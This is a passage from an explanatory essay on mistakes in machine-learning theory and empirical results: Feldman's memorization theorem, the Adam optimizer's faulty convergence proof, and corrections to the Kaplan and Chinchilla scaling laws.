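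The formula gives 0.3317, which is an average of 0.3302 and 1/3, weighted by how often a singleton turns up in each kind of sample (about 52% and 48% of the time). It fails as a lower bound because a learner can make all its mistakes in the samples where the average is too high.

### When a small discrepancy becomes a large one

Although the formula is too high by less than half a percent in this example, Assylbekov and Takhanov use another set of three-point examples to show that a slightly smaller penalty would not make the theorem true. Each point is again light with probability 2/3 and heavy with probability 1/3, but the light weight now shrinks as the sample size n grows. A heavy point is 2^(n/2) times as common as a light one, or 65,536 times when n is 32. The learner mislabels only the singleton, and only when one point appears once, another n − 1 times and the third never.

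| Draws (n) | Theorem's charge | True expected frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.158 | 0.084 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.061 | 0.0049 | 12 |
| 32 | 0.024 | 0.000019 | 1,235 |
| 64 | 0.0038 | 0.0000000003 | 13 million |

For large n, the ratio grows like (2/15) × (4/3)ⁿ.

The case n = 32 shows where the gap comes from. If we know only that a point appeared once, there is about a 7% chance that all three points are equally common and this one appeared so rarely by chance. Its frequency would then be 1/3, and this possibility accounts for nearly all of the theorem's 0.024. If we also know that another point appeared 31 times, equal frequencies are practically impossible, and the singleton is almost certainly a light point.

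So the relative error can be arbitrarily large, and no constant factor can repair the theorem for every list and sample size, whereas the theorem on natural latents needed only a large enough constant. The absolute error is small, because the learner makes its mistake in only about one sample in 2,300 when n is 32. Averaged over all samples, the mistake adds about one in 100,000 to the error rate according to the theorem, but actually adds about eight in a billion. Both figures approach zero as n grows, so anyone who cares only about this learner's overall error rate can ignore the difference.

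The Zipf calculation is more sensitive to an error in the formula because it adds up thousands of small amounts, one for each mistake. If each mistake actually added only a thousandth of the error that the formula assigns to it, the total would fall from 4 percentage points to 0.004. But the three-point examples don't show that this happens. They depend on a new list for each sample size and on an increasingly rare pattern of counts, whereas a Zipf distribution has a fixed shape and a typical sample from it contains thousands of singletons.

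### The corrected bound

The repair is to use everything the learner knows. Let q(x) be the expected frequency of point x given the whole sample, and let e(x) be the probability that the learner gets x wrong. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that

excess error = the sum of q(x) × e(x) over observed points + the sum of q(x) × r(x) over unseen points,

where r(x) is how much more often the learner's guess at an unseen label is wrong than the best available guess would be. Since r(x) is never negative, the first sum alone is a lower bound. It is also exact for any learner that guesses as well as possible on unseen points, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions about the learner.

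In Feldman's model, q(x) depends on how often x appeared and on the sample's frequency profile, which records how many points appeared zero times, once, twice and so on. The old charges are valid for all learners only if the profile makes no difference, so that points with the same count have the same expected frequency in every possible sample of that size. Otherwise, the largest safe charge for a given count is the lowest value q(x) takes across all profiles, which is 0.3302 for singletons in the first example.

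One important case meets the condition. If the weights come from a gamma distribution instead of a finite list, the frequencies follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. A point that appeared ℓ times then has expected frequency

(a + ℓ) / (Na + n),

where a is the shape parameter of the gamma distribution. With three points, three draws and a = 1, a singleton's expected frequency is 2/6, whether the other counts are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. The condition also holds, trivially, when every weight on the list is the same, because the frequencies are then known in advance.

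### Which results depended on the false step

Feldman's paper extends the theorem from single points to subpopulations, such as all photographs of one kind. This extension is also false as stated, because a subpopulation can consist of a single point. Assylbekov and Takhanov did not analyse larger subpopulations, which are the ones that matter for real images.

Three further results use the charge in their proofs: a version for noisy labels, a bound on how much limiting memorization increases error, and a similar bound for differential privacy (a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the output). All three need new proofs, but nobody has shown that they are false. The false step isn't used in the formula for the expected number of singletons or in the proof that an algorithm with limited memorization must get many unpredictable labels wrong. Only the step that converts those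 mistakes into a higher error rate is in doubt.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that Feldman co-wrote, repeats this step, claiming that the charge does not depend on the rest of the dataset. Its main results still hold because they assume n equally common subpopulations and n examples. Each subpopulation then has frequency exactly 1/n whatever the counts, and about 37% of them appear once. Brown and colleagues prove that for certain tasks of this kind, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly all the information in its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. With equal frequencies, however, every singleton is worth memorizing, so their claim that learners must also memorize useless examples relies on unequal frequencies, and its proof needs to be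 rechecked.

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its theoretical results also need checking. In its experiments, which don't depend on the theorem, one training method memorized much less with no loss of image quality.

Assylbekov and Takhanov leave the long-tail conclusion open, including the Zipf case, but part of it follows from their observation that the old charge is a correctly weighted average. A learner that guesses at random on every singleton makes mistakes at the same rate in every kind of sample, so it can't concentrate them in samples where the charge is too high. The average charge is therefore correct for this learner, and the 4 percentage points in the Zipf example stand.

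If the labels are independent fair coin flips without noise, the same reasoning covers any algorithm with a firm cap on memorization, meaning that adding an example to the training data never raises the probability of labelling it correctly by more than some γ below 1/2. Whatever the profile, such an algorithm mislabels each singleton with an average probability of at least 1/2 − γ, so its excess error is at least (1/2 − γ) × τ₁ × the expected number of singletons. A similar argument works for differential privacy if the guarantee is strong enough.

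It is still an open question whether every learner close to the best possible accuracy must memorize a large share of the singletons. A learner might memorize in some samples and not in others, and the penalty in the old formula could then overstate how much its mistakes reduce its accuracy. With 50,000 draws from a Zipf distribution, the profile probably varies too little between samples for this to matter much, but that still needs a proof. As of early December 2026, there is no known public reply from Feldman.

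### Experiments that do not use the theorem

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the explanation on real networks. They measured how much more often a network labels an example correctly when that example is in its training data. To do this, they trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those that weren't. Removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

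On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3 on a scale where 1 is complete memorization. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Many of the memorized examples were atypical, and others were outliers or mislabelled, as the long-tail argument predicts.

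Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorized training examples that noticeably improved accuracy on a particular test image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs of training example and test image, involving 888 test images. Removing the training examples in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. Some of the pairs with the strongest influence were near-duplicates, an artefact of how the dataset was assembled, but more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence and mostly showed similar images from different sets.

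This is good evidence that memorizing rare examples helps the networks people actually train, but it can't show that every accurate learner must memorize them, which the theorem was meant to prove. Whether memorization is necessary may also depend on the problem. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) found that in a linear model, fitting the training data closely can be necessary or harmful depending on the amount of noise.

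Feldman's theorem is false as stated, but a version with the same charges holds if we also assume that the profile makes no difference. We don't know whether the long-tail conclusion holds for all learners, but in the simplest version of the model it holds for learners with a hard limit on memorization.

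## The Adam optimizer: a wrong convergence proof for a method that works

Adam is an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Developers used it or a close variant to train GPT-3, Llama 2, DeepSeek-V3 and other language models, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the algorithm in *Adam*, along with a theorem that it converges on a broad class of problems. In 2018 other researchers showed that the proof was wrong and the theorem false. Most people kept using Adam as before, and it continued to work.

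### What Adam does and what the theorem promised

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, the computer uses a small batch of training examples to calculate the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The simplest method, gradient descent, moves each parameter in the direction opposite its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's size. But some parameters have far larger gradients than others, so a step size that works for one can be much too big or too small for another.

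Adam deals with this by dividing a running average of the gradients by a running measure of their size. For a parameter x with gradient g_t at step t,

m_t = β₁ × m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) × g_t

v_t = β₂ × v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) × g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t × m_t / (√v_t + ε).

Here α_t is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The original version also corrects m and v for starting at zero, but this correction soon stops mattering. If one parameter's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.01, both move by α_t at each step, because m/√v is 1 for both. β₁ and β₂ control how fast the weight on old gradients shrinks. At the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand or so.

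The theorem concerns regret. At each step t, the algorithm picks a value x_t, then receives the loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). Its regret R(T) after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single value, chosen with hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√T for any sequence of convex loss functions (ones that curve upwards or are straight) with bounded gradients. They also assumed that the values x_t stay within a bounded distance of each other, that α_t shrinks like 1/√t, and that β₁ decays over time. They noted that their analysis did not apply to non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

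### The faulty step

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which first appeared in 2018, traced the main error to the quantity

Γ_t = √v_t / α_t − √v_{t−1} / α_{t−1}.

Adam's effective step size is α_t/√v_t, so Γ is positive when the effective step shrinks and negative when it grows.

The proof bounds the regret by a sum that includes the terms (x_t − x\*)² × Γ_t, where x\* is the best value. It assumes that no distance from x\* exceeds D and replaces every squared distance with D². Nearly everything in the sum then cancels, because each Γ subtracts what the previous one added, and the remainder grows no faster than √T. But the replacement gives an upper bound only if Γ is never negative. Suppose D is 1 and Γ takes the values 5, −4, 5 and −4. The simplified sum is 2, but if the squared distances are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the true sum is 10.

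For gradient descent with a shrinking step size, Γ is never negative. In Adam, v is a moving average that gives older squared gradients less weight, so √v falls when small gradients follow a large one. The effective step can then grow, which makes Γ negative.

### How Adam reaches the worst point

Reddi and colleagues used a counterexample to show that the theorem itself was false. It has a single parameter x between −1 and 1, and the loss functions Cx, −x and −x repeat forever, where C can be any number above 2. If C is 3, the losses in each cycle add up to x, so the best value of x is −1 and the worst is 1. They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 when C is 3.

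The table shows one cycle after v has settled into a repeating pattern. Moves are given in multiples of the step size. The last two columns show the same problem with β₂ at 0.999.

| Gradient | √v (β₂ = 0.1) | Move | √v (β₂ = 0.999) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | 1.92 | −1.57 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | 1.91 | +0.52 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | 1.91 | +0.52 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68 | | −0.52 |

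Gradient descent would move x by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 step sizes per cycle, which is the right direction. With β₂ at 0.1, Adam divides the large gradient by almost its full size, then gives it little weight when scaling the small ones that follow. All three moves end up about equally long, so the two in the wrong direction outweigh the one in the right direction. Adam drifts to 1 and stays near it, and its average regret stays at about 2/3 per step.

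(Reddi and colleagues analyse a version of Adam that returns x to the nearest end of the range whenever it leaves. The original has no such step, but without it x would drift off indefinitely, and the theorem assumes that distances stay bounded.)

With β₂ at 0.999, √v hardly changes within a cycle and Adam moves in the right direction, even though Γ eventually becomes negative. Adam can therefore converge when Γ is negative, although any negative Γ invalidates the proof.

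A large β₂ doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, some longer cycle of gradients keeps Adam from converging to the optimum. They demonstrated this with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and a gradient that was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to 1 instead of −1, and it did the same when the large gradient arrived at random about 1% of the time.

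### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues' main fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one, so Γ cannot be negative. In the example with β₂ at 0.1, the divisor stays at 2.86, so the moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x moves towards −1. The drawback is that one unusually large gradient can shorten a parameter's steps for the rest of training. Reddi and colleagues also proved convergence for a version of Adam in which β₂ rises towards 1 over time. *AdaShift* (2018) pointed out that convergence doesn't always require a positive Γ.

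*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) showed that AMSGrad's convergence proof had another flaw carried over from the Adam proof. Reddi and colleagues revised the proof and kept the guarantee, but with a worse constant, because the regret bound had been missing a factor of 2/(1 − β₁). That factor is 20 when β₁ is 0.9. *ProofLoom* (2026) used Lean to confirm that an inequality in the 2018 version of the proof fails when β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0 and back.

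In Reddi and colleagues' tests, AMSGrad reached the right answer on the 101-step problem. It also had lower training and test loss than Adam on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and did considerably better than Adam at training a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. They called these experiments preliminary. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

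### Choosing the settings after the problem

The settings that people commonly use satisfy β₁ < √β₂, so Reddi and colleagues' result applies to them. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explained why this need not cause trouble in practice. Reddi and colleagues showed that for every such choice of settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails. But people who train networks start with a problem and then choose the settings, so they need to know whether every problem has settings with which Adam works, and the result does not rule this out.

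Gradient descent behaves the same way. If the loss is Lx²/2 and the step size is a constant η, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL, so x grows without limit whenever η is above 2/L. A small enough step size prevents this for any given L, but no single step size works for every L. Researchers don't treat this as a reason to give up gradient descent. Kingma and Ba, however, claimed that Adam converges on every convex problem without retuning β₂, so a single counterexample refutes their theorem, even if the problem is chosen after β₂ is set.

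Zhang and colleagues proved that unmodified Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, especially on n, the number of batches in the training data. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient must not change too abruptly, and the gradients of individual batches must not be too large compared with the overall gradient.

This theorem proves a different kind of convergence from the original. If every batch's gradient is zero wherever the overall gradient is, Adam approaches critical points, where the loss is flat. A critical point need not be the lowest minimum, or a minimum at all. The condition on batch gradients is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its training data perfectly. When the condition fails, Adam is guaranteed only to get near critical points, though it gets closer as β₂ approaches 1.

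The threshold is very demanding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, the extended journal version, give it for randomly shuffled batches as

β₂ ≥ 1 − c × (1 − β₁ⁿ) / n^5.5,

where c is at most 1. With β₁ at 0.9, ten batches already require a β₂ of about 0.999998 or more, and the default of 0.999 can't qualify if there are more than two. Real training runs use far more batches, and language models often use a β₂ of only 0.95. The theorem therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but it doesn't cover the ones people use. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is as low as it could be, and in the 2022 paper they estimated from training runs that something closer to n³ might be enough.

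They also proved that a large β₂ is sometimes necessary. For any n of at least 3, there is a problem on which Adam diverges to infinity throughout a region of low β₁ and β₂, and this region expands as n grows. The effect was milder on real data. They tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and errors were about 1.4 times as large when both values were low as when β₂ was high.

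Smaller batches mean a larger n, so the theory suggests raising β₂ when batches are small. Experiments on language models are consistent with this. In one set of results that the journal version reproduces, the best β₂ for a 1.2-billion-parameter model was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 at 2,048 or more.

### Newer results on when Adam converges

Adam can fail even when the problem is fixed before the settings are chosen. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simple problem, finding the mean of some data by minimizing the average squared distance to them. If the data take two possible values, Adam converges to the mean at every batch size only if both values are equally likely, whichever β₂ below 1 is used.

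But the error can be very small. If the data are 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.1. With the default settings and one example per batch, Adam ends up at about 0.0996, by a rough calculation. The rare value produces the largest gradients, but each of them also increases v, so Adam gives them slightly too little weight. The same effect is much stronger in the three-step example. Dereich and colleagues prove for a wider class of convex problems that, as long as Adam's parameters stay bounded, the lasting error shrinks in proportion to 1 − β₂ when batches are large enough, and in inverse proportion to the batch size.

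In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty strengthened Reddi and colleagues' original counterexample, which required β₁ < √β₂ and gradients that became very large as either setting approached 1. The new version works for every β₁ and β₂ below 1, with gradients no larger than 3. It repeats the gradients 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number that depends on β₁ and β₂, and Adam's average regret tends to 2δ/3. The same construction is a counterexample for several variants of Adam, including AdamW, which was used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

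For the default settings, their formulas require δ to be below about 0.00005, which makes the average regret at most about 0.000035. So Adam ends up at the worst possible point on this problem, but that point is only slightly worse than the best one. Rarer and larger gradients, as in the 101-step example, can make the failure more serious.

### What Adam's success showed about the theorem

Adam's success with neural networks was not good evidence for its convergence theorem, because the theorem covered only convex problems. The theorem also had to hold for every sequence of such problems, including ones designed to make Adam fail, so no number of successful training runs could establish it.

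Ordinary use probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake either. People who train networks want a low loss after a limited number of steps, and they usually can't tell whether a slightly better point was available. Many runs aren't set up to converge in the theorem's sense. GPT-3 and Llama 2, for example, finished training with step sizes at 10% of their peak. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that on a simple quadratic problem, Adam doesn't converge to any point if the step size stays above a fixed level and the batch size doesn't grow.

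Adam's success in practice shows that, with tuned settings, the gradients in real training seldom cause a failure bad enough to matter. This evidence is somewhat selective, since people adjust the settings until training works and rarely publish failed attempts.

Kingma and Ba's theorem is false as stated. The broader claim that Adam converges holds only under added conditions, including a β₂ high enough for the problem, and even then Adam often converges only to the neighbourhood of a critical point. The known conditions still don't cover the settings people normally use.

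## Scaling laws: one recommendation overturned and one that held

Before training a large language model, a developer must decide how many parameters to give it and how much text to train it on. Increasing either lowers the loss but takes more computation, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The largest models are too expensive to train twice, so developers train many small ones, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate.

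In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling law that favoured very large models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published another that favoured smaller models trained on more text. Both papers contained mistakes. Correcting the mistakes overturned the 2020 recommendation but left the main 2022 recommendation in place.

### How to split a budget

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper, modelled the loss as

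L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%, which leaves C unchanged. The second term falls by about α% of its value and the third rises by about β% of its value. The swap is worthwhile until the two changes are equal, so at the best split

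α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, so with 100 times as much compute, the model should be 10 times as large and trained on 10 times as much text. The number of tokens per parameter, D/N, is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), so it stays constant when α = β.

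The formula's exponents, which depend only on α and β, give a rule for scaling up. The number of tokens per parameter also depends on A and B, so an error can change that number a lot without affecting the rule.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) used a different formula and put the exponent *a* at about 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

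Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.5 and tested their estimate by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This was strong evidence against Kaplan's recommendation, but the reason for the error was still unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, however short the run was.

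Two papers from 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single trend line. In a large model the table hardly matters, but in a small one it can hold most of the parameters. Pearce and Song estimated that

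total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is now the count without embeddings.

Suppose N grows from one million to one billion, a factor of 1,000. The formula's total grows from 5.7 million to 1.05 billion, a factor of only about 180, so N exaggerates how fast models grow. Counting only N also makes enlarging a small model look like a poor use of computation, because adding 1% to the smaller model's N adds only 0.45% to its total. The best N therefore starts low and climbs steeply. Over this range, Pearce and Song's equations give an average exponent of about 0.71 for N, compared with 0.51 for total parameters.

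They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate Kaplan's full range of model sizes and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they chose. They also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for these was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of a more recent design than Kaplan's on two datasets. They started with a similar range of model sizes and Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and method of counting parameters, then corrected one suspected fault at a time.

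| Setup | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's key settings | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved.)

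The output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction, often shares its parameters with the embedding table, so this is much the same counting problem. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. That was longer than the best training run for some small models, so they had to train on extra text to finish warmup. The batches were also too large for small models, which took only a few hundred steps in total. When Porian and colleagues reduced the batch size, they had to raise Adam's β₂ above 0.95 to get good results, as the convergence theory in the previous section suggests.

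Hoffmann's explanation turned out to matter little. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay.

Pearce and Song could explain nearly the whole gap by the count alone, while Porian and colleagues also needed the warmup and the tuning to explain it. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much computation and tested each cause directly, so their explanation is probably more reliable.

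All these faults are worst in small models and shrink as models grow. Leaving out the output layer, for instance, understated the computation by about 90% for Porian's smallest models and 10% for the largest. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law where the faults were changing fastest, and much of the apparent growing advantage of large models came from the faults shrinking. Their internal checks couldn't reveal this. A formula they fitted to their training curves predicted nearly the same exponent as they measured directly, but both results relied on the same way of counting computation and the same warmup.

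Some of their other conclusions held. Loss does fall smoothly and predictably with scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training a large model until it stops improving wastes compute.

### The fit that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they found which run reached the lowest loss at each level of computation. Second, for each of nine fixed budgets, they trained models of various sizes and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted all five constants in the loss formula at once.

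Although the three values of a were close (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), the first two methods recommended models with 67 and 63 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while the third recommended 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this difference to a slight curve in the data and to the third method's greater weight on large runs.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found a simpler explanation. They recovered 245 of the runs from the position and colour of each dot on a chart in the original paper, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula. Their constants matched the data much better than the published ones.

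Much of the mismatch came from rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, rounding it makes the third term of the formula about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens, since (10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13.

The unrounded constants were still wrong because the program that fitted them stopped too early. It averaged the fitting error over all the runs instead of summing it. With more than 400 runs, this made each improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold long before the fit was finished. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

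The table shows what each set of results implies for Gopher's compute budget. The last three rows come from putting the constants into the formulas above.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Method 2 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Method 3, rounded constants | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Method 3, unrounded constants | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
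| Method 3, refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

In the original fit, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the budget, and Besiroglu and colleagues summarize it as about 70 tokens per parameter. Their own fit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio used for Chinchilla.

The early stop also explained why some results were suspiciously precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues, using 240 runs, got an interval about 50 times as wide. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published interval would have taken about 50² times as many, or some 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data. Each time, the program stopped almost where it started, so the estimates barely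 differed.

By the refitted formula, a developer who followed the faulty fit and trained the 40-billion-parameter model would have wasted only about 11% of the computation, because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point. Gopher's split, which was much further from the best one, wasted about half.

The faulty constants probably did more harm in other research. The loss formula is the most widely useful of the three methods because it also covers models that developers make small to save money on running them and then train for longer. Besiroglu and colleagues list several papers that relied on the published constants, including some of Epoch AI's own, and warn that many of these results may need revising.

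Using three methods gave Hoffmann and colleagues some protection. Only one method depended on the fitting program, so the main recommendation didn't rely on it, and the paper showed from the start that this method disagreed with the other two. But it took two years for an outside group to trace the disagreement to a mistake. All three methods also used the same laboratory's models and data, so if those runs had shared a fault like Kaplan's warmup, the methods could have agreed on a wrong answer.

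### Which counting errors matter

The parameter counts that the Chinchilla paper lists for 50 models also don't match the dimensions it lists for them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, and every result differed from the listed count, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the law with the listed counts, with the standard formula, and with an adjusted formula that reproduces most of the listed counts. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time, and with the standard formula it changed even less as budgets grew.

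They then distorted the counts to see how much error it would take to change the result. They multiplied every count by a constant, added a constant to every count, stretched or squeezed the range of sizes, and added random noise.

Multiplying by a constant has no effect on the scaling rule. If the reported count is M = cN, then

A/N^α = (A × c^α)/M^α.

The formula fits exactly as well as before, with the same α and a different A. Since α and β haven't changed, neither have the exponents a and b. The developer would train the same models, because runs that use equal compute under one count also use equal compute under the other. Only the reported parameter counts, and the ratios based on them, would differ. If everyone counted each parameter twice, 20 tokens per parameter would become 10.

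Adding a constant is different. Suppose the reported count is M = N + k. When N grows by 1%, M grows by only N/(N + k) of 1%. To produce the same fall in loss, the fitted exponent has to be larger than the true one:

fitted α = α × (1 + k/N).

If k is 40 million, this nearly doubles α for a model with 42 million parameters but raises it by only 0.3% for one with 15 billion. No single exponent fits both, so the fitted α is a compromise that exceeds both the true value and β. As a result, the best number of tokens per parameter appears to rise with the compute budget. If k is negative, the best number appears to fall as the budget grows.

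In the fits by Schaeffer and colleagues, α ranged from 0.20 when they subtracted 40 million parameters from every model to 0.48 when they added 40 million. With β at about 0.37, the exponent a falls from 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Leaving out the embeddings also lowers the parameter counts, and 0.65 is not far below Kaplan's 0.73.

Stretching the range of sizes also changes the slope of the trend. If the reported count grows in proportion to N^s, the fitted exponent becomes α/s, which no longer matches β. Random noise mostly made the results less certain, though large amounts of it also raised the estimated ratio.

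Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. That seems right for the errors they found, which are a roughly similar percentage for every model and so act much like a multiplier, but it would not be right for every error of that size. A 15% error in the small models alone would distort the scaling rule more than a 50% error in all of them.

### Bias in the parabola fits

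Chinchilla's second method, the parabola fit, has become especially popular because it is simple. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method gives slightly wrong answers even when the data contain no noise and follow the loss formula exactly.

To see why, take any fixed budget and let x be the size of a model divided by the best size for that budget. At the best split, α × A/N^α and β × B/D^β have the same value, which we can call K. For other splits,

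L − E = K × (x^(−α)/α + x^β/β).

On a logarithmic scale, this curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true minimum. The budget affects only K, which stretches the curve vertically, so the parabola misses by the same factor at every budget as long as researchers test the same range of x each time. The exponent is then correct, and only the recommended number of tokens is wrong.

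The error is usually small. With the published Chinchilla constants and models from 1/16 to 16 times the best size, the method underestimates the best number of tokens by about 5%. If α is three times β, the error is 23%.

A bigger problem is that researchers don't know the best size in advance, so the sizes they test may not be centred on it. The exponent is again unaffected if the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, but if the centre drifts as budgets grow, the exponent changes too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues found signs of drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model.

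On the Llama 3 data, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, following that recommendation would waste about 6.5% of the computation, worth some $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed badly centred points and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, similar cleaning cut the estimated waste from 38% to 12.5%. These estimates treat the directly fitted formula as the truth, so they measure disagreement between the two methods more than actual waste.

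The formula is only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that had lower errors in most of its comparisons. In the paper's tests on one large set of runs, the alternative reduced the error in extrapolating to other model sizes by about two-thirds, but it reduced the error in the most distant extrapolation by only 6%.

Even a correct formula can predict poorly if the runs used to fit it don't vary enough in tokens per parameter. Suppose a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. The size term and the text term then shrink together, and if α equals β, the developer cannot separate A from B, however many such runs there are. The developer could predict the loss of a larger model trained at the same ratio but could not tell whether 20 was a good choice. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested fits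 of this kind on runs with other ratios. The average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

### The rule and the number

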